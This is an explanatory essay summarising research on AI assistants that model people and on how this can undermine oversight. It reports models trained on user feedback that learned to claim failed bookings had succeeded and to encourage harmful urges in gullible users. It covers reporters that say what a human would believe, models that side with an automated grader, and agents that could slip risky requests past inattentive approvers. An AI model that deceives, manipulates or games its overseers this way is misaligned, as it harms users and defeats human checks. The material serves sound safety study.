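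In their simplest example, the assistant has no reason to interfere. It installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person can run an experiment that earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person should give up and earn nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the person can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log shows when its installation has failed. More generally, if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, at least one of the best pairs of policies involves no interference.

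The first reason to interfere arises when the assistant does have private information. Suppose the person is choosing from a list of versions of a program. The assistant can see which ones are compatible with the other software on the machine, but its only possible action is to remove versions from the list. It should remove the incompatible ones, although this counts as interference. If it could tell the person which versions are compatible, it could leave the list alone. Emmons and colleagues proved that such a channel always removes this reason to interfere, provided that sending messages carries no penalty and the person understands them. They doubt that real messages meet those conditions.

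A second reason is to find out what the person wants. In another example, the person picks one of two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and only a little about who made its ordinary processor. If neither computer is built for graphics processors, the assistant learns nothing about the stronger preference from the choice. The assistant can learn that preference by making one computer look like a graphics machine, and then use what it learns in later decisions. Communication solves this problem too, because the person can state the preference.

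The third reason is human error, which communication doesn't remove. The person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page says which setting is better and by how much, while a summary says only which is better. The researchers assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. After reading the summary, the person compares an expected 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, they earn an average of 0.73 when the better setting is worth 1 and 6.99 when it is worth 7. The overall average with the manual is 3.86, so the assistant should show the summary.

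The summary does better because it hides how little is sometimes at stake, and the Boltzmann formula assumes people make more mistakes when little is at stake. A person who has just read that one setting is better would probably choose it even if the difference were small, so the result reflects the formula more than how people behave. Emmons and colleagues attribute the result to people being more likely to misread a long document, but the calculation doesn't include length.

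The researchers also simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two parts. The person could see one part, and the assistant could see the other for some products. The assistant could also hide products from the person. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which left only its own choice. When the person chose more reliably, hiding a few products helped only if the assistant had private information, and hiding too many made less use of what the person knew.

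A person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it. For example, if they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more from the short list than from the full one. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception", and they prove that interference is never necessary if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of its individual actions. But few users know their assistant's policy, so they can't tell from a shortened list whether the assistant left things out to help them or for a worse reason. The researchers suggest that assistants could disclose when they hide something and let the user override that choice.

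### Reporting what the person would believe

A supervisor who can't see everything might ask the agent what happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why training an agent to answer such questions could go wrong. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look good.

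To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers therefore imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they can't follow. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

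- The direct translator takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

If a person asked a kitchen robot where the onions are, a robot that worked as a direct translator would answer from its record of the kitchen, while a human simulator would answer from its record of the person's beliefs. While the person is watching, the two records agree, so both robots would give the same answer. An honest answer matters most when the person is mistaken, and that is the only case in which the two answers would differ.

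If the people who label the training examples never make a mistake, both reporters get a perfect score, so the examples can't distinguish the two. If they do make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if a trick fools them into mislabeling 20 of 1,000 examples, the simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels and the translator reproduces only 980.

More cameras would help in practice, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that fool those too. Another idea is to look for signs that the reporter is simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity. If the second model learns to do this easily, the reporter probably contains a model of human reasoning. However, an honest reporter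 also has to know what people mean by words such as "diamond", so both honest and simulating reporters will contain some information about people.

Christiano and colleagues did not build such a system, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method that could plausibly fail. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do learn to track the judge's opinion.

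### Telling susceptible users what they want to hear

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, mostly Llama-3-8B, to get thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The models had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting.

In one setting, the model tried to book something for the user with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The assistant that turned logging on made the opposite choice about whether to reveal an error, but it was rewarded only when things went well for the person, while this model was rewarded when the user was pleased.

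In another setting, users told the model about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. The researchers called the second group gameable and gave them background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so it had found other cues. In effect, training on feedback had led the model to form a user model and rewarded it for exploiting it.

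The harm was hard to detect and prevent. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

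All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would give such feedback. It does show that a small minority is enough for a model to learn to give bad advice, because a model that can tell users apart can give it only to those who reward it and lose no reward from the others. Paid raters are harder to target this way because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer.

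### Siding with the grader

During much of a model's training today, a program called an automated grader scores its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does what it believes the grader will reward when its developers want something else. The researchers created this conflict because a model that serves its developers and one that serves the grader behave identically as long as the two agree, like the two reporters in the vault.

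The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. They used training instead of a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test. Each copy then did a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models came from two points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

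| Point in training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The later model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise even though, according to the documents, its developers would have preferred that it complete the task.

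In 14 further coding evaluations, the documents concerned style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users or developers rose during training, though the amount varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, its preference changed comparatively little. In another model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, changing the beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

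These results come from unfinished models, and safety training might have changed the results. They also don't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But they are stronger evidence than a model's own explanations, because the researchers changed one belief and measured the effect. An AI of this kind has learned to model its overseer, and it behaves well only as far as it expects the overseer to reward that. If a test looks like something a grader would score, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how the AI will act when it thinks nobody is scoring.

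### How closely people check

People can catch misbehaviour only if they are looking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked permission before each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, people also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

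Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The data fit either interpretation because they don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It also asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

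Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from Anthropic's earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

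Suppose the person in the off-switch game approves actions at these rates, 97% of good ones and 86.4% of bad ones. Deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.97 − 0.4 × 20 × 0.864 = −1.1, which is slightly better than acting without asking but worse than switching off. The calculation is rough because the two percentages come from different groups, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Still, the agent learns very little from the approval of a person who has stopped reading.

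An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and Anthropic made it the default in place of most requests. The company had an interest in the comparison because it was explaining a product decision. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the checker would still have let 11% through.

People reviewed plans much more critically, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people exercise judgement when a request gives them something to judge. An agent that estimated its supervisor's attention could save its requests for decisions that need a person. It could also use that estimate to slip in a risky request after fifty harmless ones, although neither dataset shows an agent doing so.

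### Should agents model people at all?

One way to prevent such misuse is to build systems that know as little as possible about people. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into safe designs of this kind. Their main concern is that human checks are less informative when the system has a model of human judgement. In their example, an advanced AI system designs a city's transport network and people inspect the result. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good, but a system that also knows what people approve of may have made the design look good to them.

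Suppose half of the designs a system might propose are good, and inspectors pass 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. If the system can present bad designs so well that 80% of them pass, the probability drops to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 0.53, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

*Thoughts on Human Models* adds that mistakes in building a system are more dangerous when the system knows a lot about people. If a programming error reversed the sign of the objective, a system that had learned human preferences might work against those preferences, while one that solved abstract puzzles would just solve them badly. It would also take only a small change to turn a system that models people well into one that manipulates them. Consistent with this, Williams and colleagues found that rewarding user approval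 was enough to turn a harmless model into a manipulative one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also explain why it is difficult to avoid modelling people. People usually describe tasks vaguely, and it is hard to see how a system could work out what they mean without modelling them. Even an apparently neutral task carries information about the people who set it, and a transport network has to suit its passengers. Human oversight adds to this information, because a system that learns from people's comments on its reasoning also learns about those people. How much a system needs to know about people depends heavily on its task. It could predict how a protein folds with almost no model of people, but it would need more than that to run a marketing campaign.

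Cooperative tasks are near the marketing end of that range. A robot with no model of the person can't tell that they are about to look for onions in the wrong place, or that they haven't seen the pot boiling over. It also couldn't support oversight very well, because telling a supervisor what they have missed requires estimating what they have noticed. To behave predictably, a robot needs some idea of what the person expects. Even in the off-switch game, the robot's reason to defer comes from a model in which the person's decisions reflect what they want.

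Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that designers should decide early whether to model people, and then either do it very well or not at all. Developers of assistants based on language models have in effect already chosen to model people, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Designers can still influence where an agent uses its partner model. The kitchen robot needs it to decide whether to mention the chipped bowl, but should not consult it when the person asks whether the bowl is chipped. A designer can enforce that rule in a program that keeps separate records of the kitchen and of the person's beliefs. A trained network mixes this information together, which is why Christiano and colleagues could not rule out the human simulator.
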